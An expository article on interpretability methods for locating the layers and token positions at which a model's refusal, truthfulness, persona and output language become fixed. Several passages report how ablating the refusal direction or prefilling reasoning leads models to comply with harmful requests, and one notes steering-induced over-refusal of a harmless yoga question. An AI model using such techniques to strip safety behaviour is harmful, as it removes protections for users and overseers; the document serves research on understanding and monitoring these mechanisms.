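# Where in a language model's layers refusal, truthfulness, persona and output language are decided

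## Layers, token positions and what it means to commit

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, sixteen in some small models and eighty or more in large ones. A chat model's reply also has properties that belong to the reply as a whole and not to any single token: whether the model refuses the request, whether it says what it internally represents as true, which character it speaks as, and which language it writes in. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have tried to find the layers at which each property becomes fixed. Their answers depend a good deal on what they count as "fixed".

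### From tokens to a prediction

The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer then adds something to that vector. A layer has two parts. Its attention block copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current one, and its feed-forward block processes each token's vector on its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as the residual stream: the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

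$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ and $F_l(h_l)$ is the layer's output, attention and feed-forward together. (The attention part also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, which the short notation leaves out.) Since layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

After the last layer, number $L$, the model rescales the resulting vector, $h_{L+1}$, and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

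$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{L+1})\,W)$$

This step uses only the last vector, $h_{L+1}$, so the layers below can affect the next token only through that vector.

Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers usually compare them by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 0.5. The best support for this convention comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025). *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* trained a linear map from each layer of Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to each layer of the 14-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

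Relative depth is only a convention, and absolute depth may matter too. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) examines how two small models find a rhyme. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, rhyming words appear at layer 14 and persist to the output. In Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, they appear around layer 11 and fade before the end. Jacopin suggests that holding on to such a choice takes more than 16 layers, but the evidence comes from these two models alone, and the revised paper calls the idea a hypothesis.

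Different properties of one answer can become fixed at different layers of the same pass. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia-6.9B multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. Partway through the pass, they overwrote the model's vector with one from a different task, in which the valid answers were "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it past a transition near the middle. The kind of answer had become fixed at that transition, and the model chose among the valid options over the remaining layers.

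### Four depths that "deciding" runs together

Suppose a user asks a ten-layer model to write an email that will trick a colleague into revealing her bank password, and the model replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that." The model predicts "Sorry" from the vector at the last token of the prompt, and an experimenter follows that vector through the layers.

From layer 3 on, a simple classifier (a probe) can tell from this vector whether a request is harmful, but later layers do not necessarily depend on that information yet. If the experimenter edits the vector after layer 3 so that it resembles the vector of a harmless request in this one respect, the model still refuses, because attention in layers 4 and 5 copies the information again from the words of the request.

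After layer 5, however, the same edit makes the model write the email, because the harm signal at this position has begun to cause the refusal. The edit still works after layer 6 but fails after layer 7 and every later layer. By then, layers 6 and 7 have converted the harm signal into a separate signal for refusing, and no later layer uses the original. For this edit, the refusal's commitment depth is layer 7, the layer after which the edit no longer changes the reply.

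Last, the experimenter uses the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the vector after each layer. Through layer 8, the most likely token is a bland one like "The". From layer 9 it is "Sorry", so the refusal is now visible in the predicted tokens. One could defend layer 3, 5, 7 or 9 as the place where this model decides to refuse.

Whether a decision is irreversible depends on the intervention. If the experimenter erases the refusal signal instead of the harm signal, the edit might still work after layer 8, which would make the commitment depth 9. Overwriting the whole vector with one from a harmless prompt works even after layer 10, because the output step uses only that vector. No layer is final against every edit, so a commitment depth is nearly meaningless unless the intervention is specified.

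Measurements on real models show similar gaps. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Meta's 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B represents a user's unstated expertise. A probe at layer 8 picked the right one of four expertise levels 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Yet when they added the difference between an expert and a novice to the vector at that layer, almost none of it reached the last layer (0.01, where 1 means complete transfer). Transfer was 0.86 at layer 36 and exceeded 0.9 by layer 40, although the probe could barely read expertise by then, so a signal can have a strong causal effect where a simple classifier misses it.

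The lack of effect at layer 8 is better supported than the rise in effect at later layers. Later changes pass through fewer layers that could dilute them, so some rise with depth would appear in any model, though random vectors of the same size produced no comparable rise. The work also covers only one model and 28 synthetic dialogues. A similar order may hold during training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found that information became readable within the first thousand steps and showed in the models' outputs later. Causal effects were mostly absent, and those that did appear came last.

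Refusal is one example of irreversibility. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped activations between matched requests that differ in harmfulness and tracked an internal measure of refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, removing harmful content lowered that measure at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 16, removing it had no reliable effect, but adding it still raised the measure, so the model had by then committed with respect to removing harm but not adding it. OLMo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, still responded to removal at layer 16, though it refuses so seldom that this result rests on the internal measure alone.

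Ignoring such differences can produce a spurious finding. In a companion paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson describes an index of how much more strongly refusal responds to added harm than to removed harm. At layer 16, the two models' scores differed by 1.03, which looked like a basic difference in how they refuse. At layer 12, before either model had committed, the gap was 0.26, which is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

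The predicted tokens can also be misleading. According to Gupta and colleagues, early layers tend to predict very common tokens regardless of context, and in Pythia-6.9B later layers replace about 80 per cent of the most common first-layer guesses. Many refusals open with "I", but so do many helpful replies. An early "I" under the lens is therefore not evidence of a refusal.

### Depth in layers and depth in tokens

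All of this concerns a single pass at a single position. To write a reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs a new pass through all the layers for that token. Attention in the new pass can draw on the vectors of all earlier tokens, but the new token's own vector starts again at the first layer. A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes, and a property of the reply may become fixed in the first pass or the hundredth. For instance, safety training that shapes only the first few tokens of a reply is shallow in tokens, regardless of which layers it acts on.

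Chat software wraps the user's words in a template, with control tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last token of this formatted prompt, called the prompt-end position. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that vectors at the end of the user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while vectors at the prompt-end position group by whether the model will refuse. They add in a post on the work that deleting the template tokens after the instruction makes models refuse harmful requests much less often, so at least part of the refusal forms at those tokens.

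Some choices are not settled when the prompt ends, especially in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the start of the reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When it began with an argument that the request was harmful, the model switched to refusing on all seven harmless requests. When it began with the opposite argument, the model complied with six of ten harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and with five of ten when the test was repeated. The samples are tiny, but they show that this model's refusals are not always final when the reply begins.

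In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured where in its text a model commits to an answer. They gave Qwen3-4B simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and had it write several lines before its verdict. At every token they computed the probability that the model would go on to answer yes or no. They counted the model as committed from the first token at which its eventual answer had at least 88 per cent of the probability and stayed in the lead from then on. On average, this point came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the task. In one task the model got 16 per cent of the questions wrong, and its early preference still matched its eventual answer, so the preference tracks what the model will say rather than what is true.

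Models settle less smoothly on harder choices. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), models choosing among four actions changed their leading option six times on average before settling on one, typically around the middle of the reasoning.

Models can commit at different token positions even on the same task. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyme at the line break before the line that ends with it. Jacopin tried similar edits on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and found that edits at the line break had no effect. In the worked example for Gemma, inserting the feature for "around" at the last prompt token raised that word's probability to 0.457, while inserting it at any other position left the probability near zero.

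Layer depth and token position also interact. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B for the earlier tokens of a text, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed. If the same holds for refusal, truthfulness, persona and output language, a choice that a model makes in its upper layers affects the rest of the reply mainly through the token it emits. For example, once the model has emitted "Sorry", later passes continue from that word. The layer at which a prediction emerges also shifts along the reply. For three-token facts such as "New York City", Gupta and colleagues found that the first token emerged around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. A depth measured on the first token of a refusal may therefore not apply to later tokens.

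Refusal, truthfulness, persona and language are worth comparing because one reply has all four and they can vary separately. For example, a model can refuse in Portuguese while playing a pirate. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the order in which these properties are fixed limits which can influence which. If a persona becomes fixed at layer 10 and a refusal at layer 16, the persona can affect the refusal at that token, but not the reverse. The four also become apparent at different points in the text. Readers can usually identify the language from the first word and a refusal from the first few, but a falsehood may depend on one noun in the third paragraph.

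A property that becomes fixed late may be easier to subvert, because an attacker who edits activations or cuts off the last layers has more points at which to change it. It may also be easier to monitor, because a developer has more layers in which to detect the coming behaviour and intervene before it becomes fixed. Both claims need testing.

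## How researchers measure the depth of a decision

Probes and lenses read the residual stream without changing it. Patching, steering and ablation change it to test the effect on the reply. Reading takes much less compute, because one recorded pass yields a vector for every layer, while a causal test needs a new pass for each layer, position and strength. But the two approaches can place the same decision at layers more than half the model's depth apart, so sweeping every layer with a probe or lens is not enough to establish where the decision is made.

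### Probes

A probe predicts a property of the prompt or the reply from the vector at one layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the linear version as

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h_l + b_{\text{probe}})$$

The probe learns the weights $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$ from labelled examples, and $g$ is usually the softmax function. To find the depth of a decision, a researcher trains one probe per layer and notes where accuracy on new examples rises above chance.

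A flexible probe can score well just by exploiting regularities in the labels. To rule this out, researchers train a second probe on the same vectors with shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much comparing a probe with a control can matter. Two-layer probes on six models predicted an object's colour, with the right answer in their top ten 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but the control probes scored 88 to 99 per cent. There are so few common colour words that a probe can score this well without using information about the object.

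Good selectivity shows that the information is present, but later layers may never use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They split the vector at layer 20 into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Then they ranked the features by how strongly the probe weights them, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features were on both lists. Removing features that were on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that only the probe favoured and 1 per cent for random ones. The gap narrowed when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested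 them on the other. The figures were then 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent, so the features that only the probe favoured do have some effect on the model.

A probe's accuracy curve across layers can be uninformative or plainly wrong about where a model makes a decision. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe on the model Chameleon-7B that was perfect at every layer, so the curve had no rise to locate. Intervening along a single direction at layer 5 nonetheless had an effect of 33 percentage points. In a second model, BAGEL, the probe was just as good, but the matching intervention had no reliable effect.

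Probes can also mislead in both directions within one model. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes could read little there. Choosing the layer where probes worked best would therefore have placed the decision too late.

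### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens needs no labels, because it uses the model's own vocabulary. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. If $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, the model's final scores are

$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big)W$$

and the logit lens simply drops the sum, which holds everything that the remaining layers will add:

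$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. A researcher can then find the prediction depth, which is Belrose and colleagues' term for the number of layers after which the top-ranked token stops changing.

The lens can fail because a middle layer feeds into later layers and needn't use the format that the output step expects. Belrose and colleagues found that at more than half of the layers in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often just returned the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was also heavily biased towards certain tokens. Its predictions, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits.

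Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this. It gives each layer an affine map, that is, a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, which translates the layer's vector into the format of the last one:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The constant $b_l$ makes up for whatever the skipped layers add on average, and $A_l$ corrects for differences in how layers encode the same thing. Both start out as "no change". Training leaves the model itself alone and adjusts the map to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's final prediction $p$ and the lens prediction $q_l$:

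$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_l)\big]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output, right or wrong, so it gains nothing by learning facts that the model lacks. Belrose and colleagues also checked that the lens and the model rely on similar information. They looked for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then removed the same directions from the model. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

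The choice of lens can considerably change the measured depth of a decision. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best" to "worst". The logit lens showed the relevant mechanism only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it six layers earlier in the same model.

The tuned lens can also place a decision too early. Because it learns to predict the outcome, it may, like any probe, pick up cues that correlate with the outcome but that later layers ignore. Gupta and colleagues suspected that the training itself might make very common tokens dominate the early layers. They ruled out this artefact by training lenses with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token, which still dominated. Their patching experiment on multiple-choice questions, which did not use the lens, put the transition at about the same layer as the lens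 did.

### Activation patching

Patching tests what an activation causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If "Paris" now gains on "Rome", that activation carried information about the landmark. The two prompts agree in everything else, so the patch leaves the rest of the computation alone. With $m$ as the difference between the scores for "Paris" and "Rome", the usual measure of success is

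$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{unpatched}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if the model behaves exactly as it did on the source prompt.

The result also depends on which run supplies the activations. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a model refuses only if it detects both a dangerous topic and a request for instructions. Adding one of these signals to a harmless run does not cause a refusal, but removing either from a harmful run stops it. If either signal were enough on its own, adding one would cause a refusal, but removing only one would not stop it. A structure like this second one may explain why Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16 still responded to added harm but not to removed harm.

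A null result is hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, attention components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. One study found that they compensated for about 70 per cent of the resulting loss, so an important component can look minor. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched LLaMA-2 13B one layer at a time and found an average effect of about zero at every layer. Either the computation is spread over many layers or the patch missed it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. For StableLM, the same test produced recovery values above 1, which are impossible for a valid patch, and the paper treats them as a fault in its code for that model.

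*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the scoring rule or the method of corrupting the prompt could also lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Onset and last chance

An experimenter who repeats a patch at every layer gets a curve. Whether it rises or falls depends on what the patch replaces.

Researchers can copy the whole vector at the prompt-end position from a donor run into the target run, one layer at a time. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation at layer $N$ already reflects every earlier layer of the donor run. A vector copied at an early layer carries little of the donor's answer, and later layers rebuild the original answer from the rest of the prompt, whereas one copied at a late layer carries the finished outcome. The effect of the copy therefore grows with depth, and the layer where it starts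 to rise sharply is the onset, from which this vector contains the decision. The vector also contains everything else about the donor's next token, so the donor prompt should differ from the target prompt only in the property under study. The multilingual patching study in the section on reply language uses donor controls for this reason.

Researchers can change something the decision depends on, such as the vectors at particular words in the prompt, and see whether the output changes. This works in early layers, because later layers still use those vectors, but fails once the layers that use them have run. The effect therefore falls with depth, and after the point where it reaches zero, changing those vectors no longer affects the decision. Jacopin measured this for factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B, using 89 pairs of prompts with different subjects. Replacing the vectors at the subject's tokens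 with those of the other subject changed the prediction in 22.5 per cent of cases at layers 0 to 3, in 17.6 per cent at layers 8 to 11 and in none of 596 cases at layers 12 to 15.

Another made-up ten-layer model lets us compare the two curves. It gives a harmful request a refusal score of 100 and a harmless one a score of 0, and it refuses when the score is above 50. Layers 2, 3 and 4 respectively copy 20, 50 and 30 points of the harm signal from the words of the request to a template token that follows them. Layers 6, 7 and 8 then respectively copy 30, 40 and 30 per cent of what the template token holds to the prompt-end position.

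The table shows how much each of two edits changes the final score, in points. In the upper row, the model runs on a harmful request, and the experimenter replaces the vectors at the request's words with vectors from a harmless run. In the lower row, the model runs on a harmless request, and the experimenter inserts the prompt-end vector from a harmful run.

| Edit made after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
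|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced (score falls by) | 100 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt-end vector copied (score rises by) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the experimenter replaces the words after layer 3, the template token already holds 70 points and receives no more, so the final score is 70 and the model still refuses. By this measure, the refusal's commitment depth is layer 3, a relative depth of 0.3. Copying the prompt-end vector first causes a refusal when the vector is taken after layer 7, which gives a relative depth of 0.7 that is also correct.

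Neither edit has any effect after layers 4 and 5, because the signal is then on the template token, which neither edit changes. An experimenter who ran only these two sweeps might conclude that nothing relevant happens at those layers. Real models may well hold signals temporarily on template tokens too, given that Zhao and colleagues weakened refusal by deleting the template tokens that follow the instruction.

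If the experimenter had replaced every position except the prompt end, the upper row would have been 100 through layer 5, then 70, 30 and 0, which is exactly 100 minus the lower row. This is because replacing everything but the prompt-end vector in a harmful run creates the same mixture as inserting a harmful run's prompt-end vector into a harmless run. A gap between the two curves is therefore a sign that the upstream edit missed some place that held the information.

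The architecture determines the ends of both curves. After the last layer, copying the prompt-end vector always works, and changing an earlier token's vector always fails because no attention remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt. Researchers can learn about a particular model only from the layers in between.

Researchers use "commitment" to mean different things. In Jacopin's work on factual recall, it means the last chance to change the answer. In *The Hard Decision Layer* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), a model "commits" at the layer where its answer rises most steeply under the logit lens, which is an onset. Zhang and colleagues use the word for a position in the text rather than a layer.

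### Steering and ablation sweeps

Steering adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers usually compute the direction $d$ as a difference between two averages, for instance the mean vector over prompts that show a behaviour minus the mean over prompts that do not, and then set

$$h_l' = h_l + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ controls the strength. Ablation removes a direction $w$ by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it:

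$$\tilde{h}_l = h_l - \frac{h_l \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

Repeating either edit at each layer gives a sweep, and the next section describes one for refusal.

The layer where steering works best is not necessarily the layer where the model normally makes the choice. A change made at an early layer passes through more of the layers that follow, which may amplify or erase it, and a strong enough change can produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses without steering. Nadaf tried eight steering strengths at every layer and reported the best combination, a common practice that biases scores upward.

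In Jacopin's rhyme experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the effect of injecting a feature depended heavily on the layer. Injecting the feature for a new rhyme word at layer 16 multiplied that word's probability by 160,000. The factor fell to 1,300 at layer 19, 770 at layer 22 and 610 at layer 25, the last layer. In the worked example, the word's probability started at about one in twenty million, so even a 610-fold increase leaves it very unlikely.

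Ablation has the opposite weakness. If the behaviour survives, the model may hold a second copy of the information, and if it disappears, the edit may have damaged something else. To guard against damage, Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, removed the same number of random features for comparison, and measured the size of the edit, which removed 5.7 per cent of the vector's length on average. These checks make a flipped answer fairly convincing evidence that the model was using the removed features.

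Some effects measured in late layers come partly from the method itself. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) ablated the answer token's direction at four depths. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 per cent of cases on one reasoning task, and the effect clearly peaked in the late layers. But removing a token's direction near the output nearly deletes that token's score. The paper does not claim a general rule about late layers.

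Researchers can also skip whole layers. Jacopin had Gemma write ten couplets under each of several conditions. Gemma rhymed two of the ten normally and none when layers 22 to 25 were skipped, a difference too small to count as evidence by itself. But it rhymed eight when only layers 24 and 25 were skipped. Comparing the two skipping conditions suggests that layers 22 and 23 matter for rhyming, though ten couplets per condition are too few to establish this.

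### Why a lens can date a decision too late

A lens can detect a decision only once it appears as a preference for particular tokens, and many decisions exist in another form first. For example, a refusal might already be determined while the choice between "Sorry" and "I" is still open, and until that choice is made, the lens may rank neither token first. This limit affects measurements of refusal, truthfulness, persona and output language, because all four are properties of a reply rather than tokens.

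Nadaf compared the two kinds of depth on 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's past tense. The steering direction for each task was the mean vector from prompts with worked examples minus the mean from prompts without them. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the past-tense direction worked best when added at about layer 14, but the correct word became readable with the logit lens only at layer 24. The directions decode to gibberish, even those that steer with over 90 per cent accuracy. Nadaf concludes that they encode an instruction ("put this in the past tense") rather than an answer. If so, the model would carry out the instruction over the ten layers in between.

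The most extreme case concerns capital cities in the base version of the same model. Steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88 per cent of the time, but the logit lens ranked it among the ten most likely tokens in at most 5.6 per cent of cases at any layer, including layer 32. The tuned lens did no better. Some of this gap must come from the scoring. After the last layer the lens is the model's output, so a low score there means that the unsteered model was not about to name the capital. The steering test also counted the capital anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens test covered only one position. The past-tense result, where both methods eventually succeed, is more reliable.

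Steering worked but the logit lens failed in ten combinations of task and model. In five of them, a better decoder, a two-layer probe with a control task, recovered the answer. On the capitals task, the probe worked best at layer 2, with a selectivity of 0.27. The answer was therefore partly available in an early layer, in a form that the model's output step cannot decode. In the other five combinations, none of the decoders Nadaf tried recovered the answer.

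### When predictions settle

The layer at which a model's next-token prediction settles varies between examples. Belrose and colleagues measured this layer, called the prediction depth, for Pythia 12B on 11 multiple-choice tasks and compared it with the point in training at which the model had learned each example. Predictions tended to settle at later layers for examples the model had learned later (correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 across tasks), which suggests that harder examples take more layers.

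Depth also depends on the kind of word being predicted. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that when Pythia-6.9B or Llama 3 8B outputs a determiner such as "the", that word first reaches the top rank around layer 5 of 32. Nouns, verbs and adjectives reach it closer to layer 20. One-token answers to factual questions appear around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. The order is the same if depth is measured by the last time a word reaches the top rank instead of the first.

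Aravindan and Kejriwal argue for something more definite in multiple-choice questions. They used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters at every layer and averaged the rank of the letter that the model would eventually choose. The "hard decision layer" is the one at which this average improves most:

$$l_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_{l}\,\big[\overline{\mathrm{rank}}_{l-1} - \overline{\mathrm{rank}}_{l}\big]$$

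The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows how often the top-ranked letter was correct on one of the datasets, QASC, where random guessing would score 0.25.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Relative depth | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
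| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The layer hardly moved between datasets, with different numbers of options, or after fine-tuning on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions. The main exception was Llama on graduate-level questions, where fine-tuning moved it from layer 23 to layer 18. The name fits Qwen, since almost nothing changes after layer 25. It fits Llama and Granite less well, because both gain another 15 or 16 points of accuracy in later layers. Even Qwen gained 20 points after the supposed decision when the options were labelled with Roman numerals.

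Another reason for caution is that the formula returns a layer for any model, however gradual its curve, because some step is always the largest. The evidence also comes entirely from the logit lens, so chance-level accuracy before layer 25 may mean that Qwen's activations do not yet encode a preference, or that they encode one in a form the lens cannot decode. Aravindan and Kejriwal also suggest that larger models decide earlier, but they tested only one model from each of four families, and these models differ in many ways besides size.

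Jacopin's case for early commitment rests on causal tests. Once Gemma 2 2B had settled on a rhyme, injecting a contradictory feature at layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the original strength, did not change the rhyme. Only injecting features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, could steer the rhyme to a chosen word. Six other methods never produced the intended word. One of them replaced the whole vector at the critical position with one from another prompt. This sharply cut the score of the model's preferred word, by 9.72 units, so the vector clearly mattered.

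For ordinary text, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports the first layer at which the tuned lens ranks the true next token highest, using 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text and GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. For 9.7 per cent of tokens, this happens by the end of layer 0, the first layer. Layers 1 to 4 add little more than 1 per cent each, layers 7 to 9 about 6 per cent each, and the last two layers 3.7 and 3.0 per cent. For the remaining 53 per cent, the true next token does not rank highest at any layer.

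Balogh calls this "lock-in", but it is not final. The correct token ranks first after at least one layer in about 47 per cent of cases, and the finished model gets 39 per cent right. So in about one in six of the cases where the correct token ranked first at some point, a later layer replaced it with a wrong one. The measured accuracy also depends on the lens. After layer 6 the tuned lens is right 19.0 per cent of the time and the logit lens 10.8 per cent, and the gap disappears only at the last layer.

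### What a depth claim has to state

A claim such as "the model decides at layer 12" can be checked only if it names the model, the token position, the intervention and its strength, the control, and the relative depth. Jacopin's result on factual recall can serve as an example. The model is Llama 3.2 1B, the position is the subject's tokens, and the intervention replaces their vectors with those of another subject. The last chance to change the prediction this way comes before layer 12 of 16, a relative depth of 0.75. As a control, the same replacement at tokens that belong only to the sentence template changed 3.4 per cent of predictions, against 15.2 per cent for tokens that carry the fact.

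For a claim that rests on a probe, Barez and colleagues ask for a control task, the simplest probe that will do, the trend across all layers as well as the best layer, results from several random seeds and data splits, and a causal test. Researchers who report a lens result should name the lens they used. Those who plot a curve of causal effects should state what they replaced in the model, since that determines whether the curve shows the layer where the decision first appears or the last layer where an intervention can still change it.

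## How a model recognises harm and produces a refusal

Most research on where refusal happens builds on a 2024 finding that, in many chat models, a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether the model refuses. Later experiments separated recognising harm from refusing. It is less clear how many layers apart the two are, partly because some researchers treat refusal as a choice and others treat it as a set of words.

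### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after each instruction. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful mean to get a candidate direction. They then tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one that most affected refusal while having little effect on the model's other behaviour.

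Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction, refusals fell sharply and the models wrote unsafe content, so refusal depends on this direction. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

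Arditi and colleagues added the direction at one layer but ablated it at all layers and positions, so the ablation doesn't show which layer matters. Reblitz-Richardson removed it at only one layer, layer 16 of 32 in OLMo-3-7B, and refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly complied with 17, whereas removing random directions changed no decisions. The direction clearly affects refusal at that layer, but removing it there doesn't simply turn refusal off.

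Models also differ in how much their refusal depends on a single direction. Using another form of the ablation, Reblitz-Richardson eliminated refusals in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B but only reduced them from 90 to 47.5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Other directions probably contribute to refusal in that model.

The direction could represent the harmfulness of the request, the model's upcoming refusal, or a mixture of the two. The models refused nearly every harmful instruction and hardly any harmless one, so the two sets of prompts used to find the direction differ in both harmfulness and refusal.

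### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues based their distinction between the end of the instruction and the prompt-end position on requests that the models got wrong. At the end of the instruction, the representations of harmful requests that a model accepted lie close to those of harmful requests it refused, but at the prompt-end position they lie close to those of harmless requests it accepted.

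The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish their effects.

Zhao and colleagues devised the reply-inversion test, in which the prompt describes a request, followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The answer that sounds like agreement therefore marks the request as harmful, and the one that sounds like a refusal marks it as harmless. The table gives the typical answers they report.

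| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake result in the last column is weak evidence, because the answer would also have stayed at "No" if steering did nothing. The bomb result is more informative. If the refusal direction meant "harmful", adding it should have left the answer at "Certainly", but the answer changed to "No". In this test, the refusal direction pushes the model towards negative words even when they imply that a bomb is harmless.

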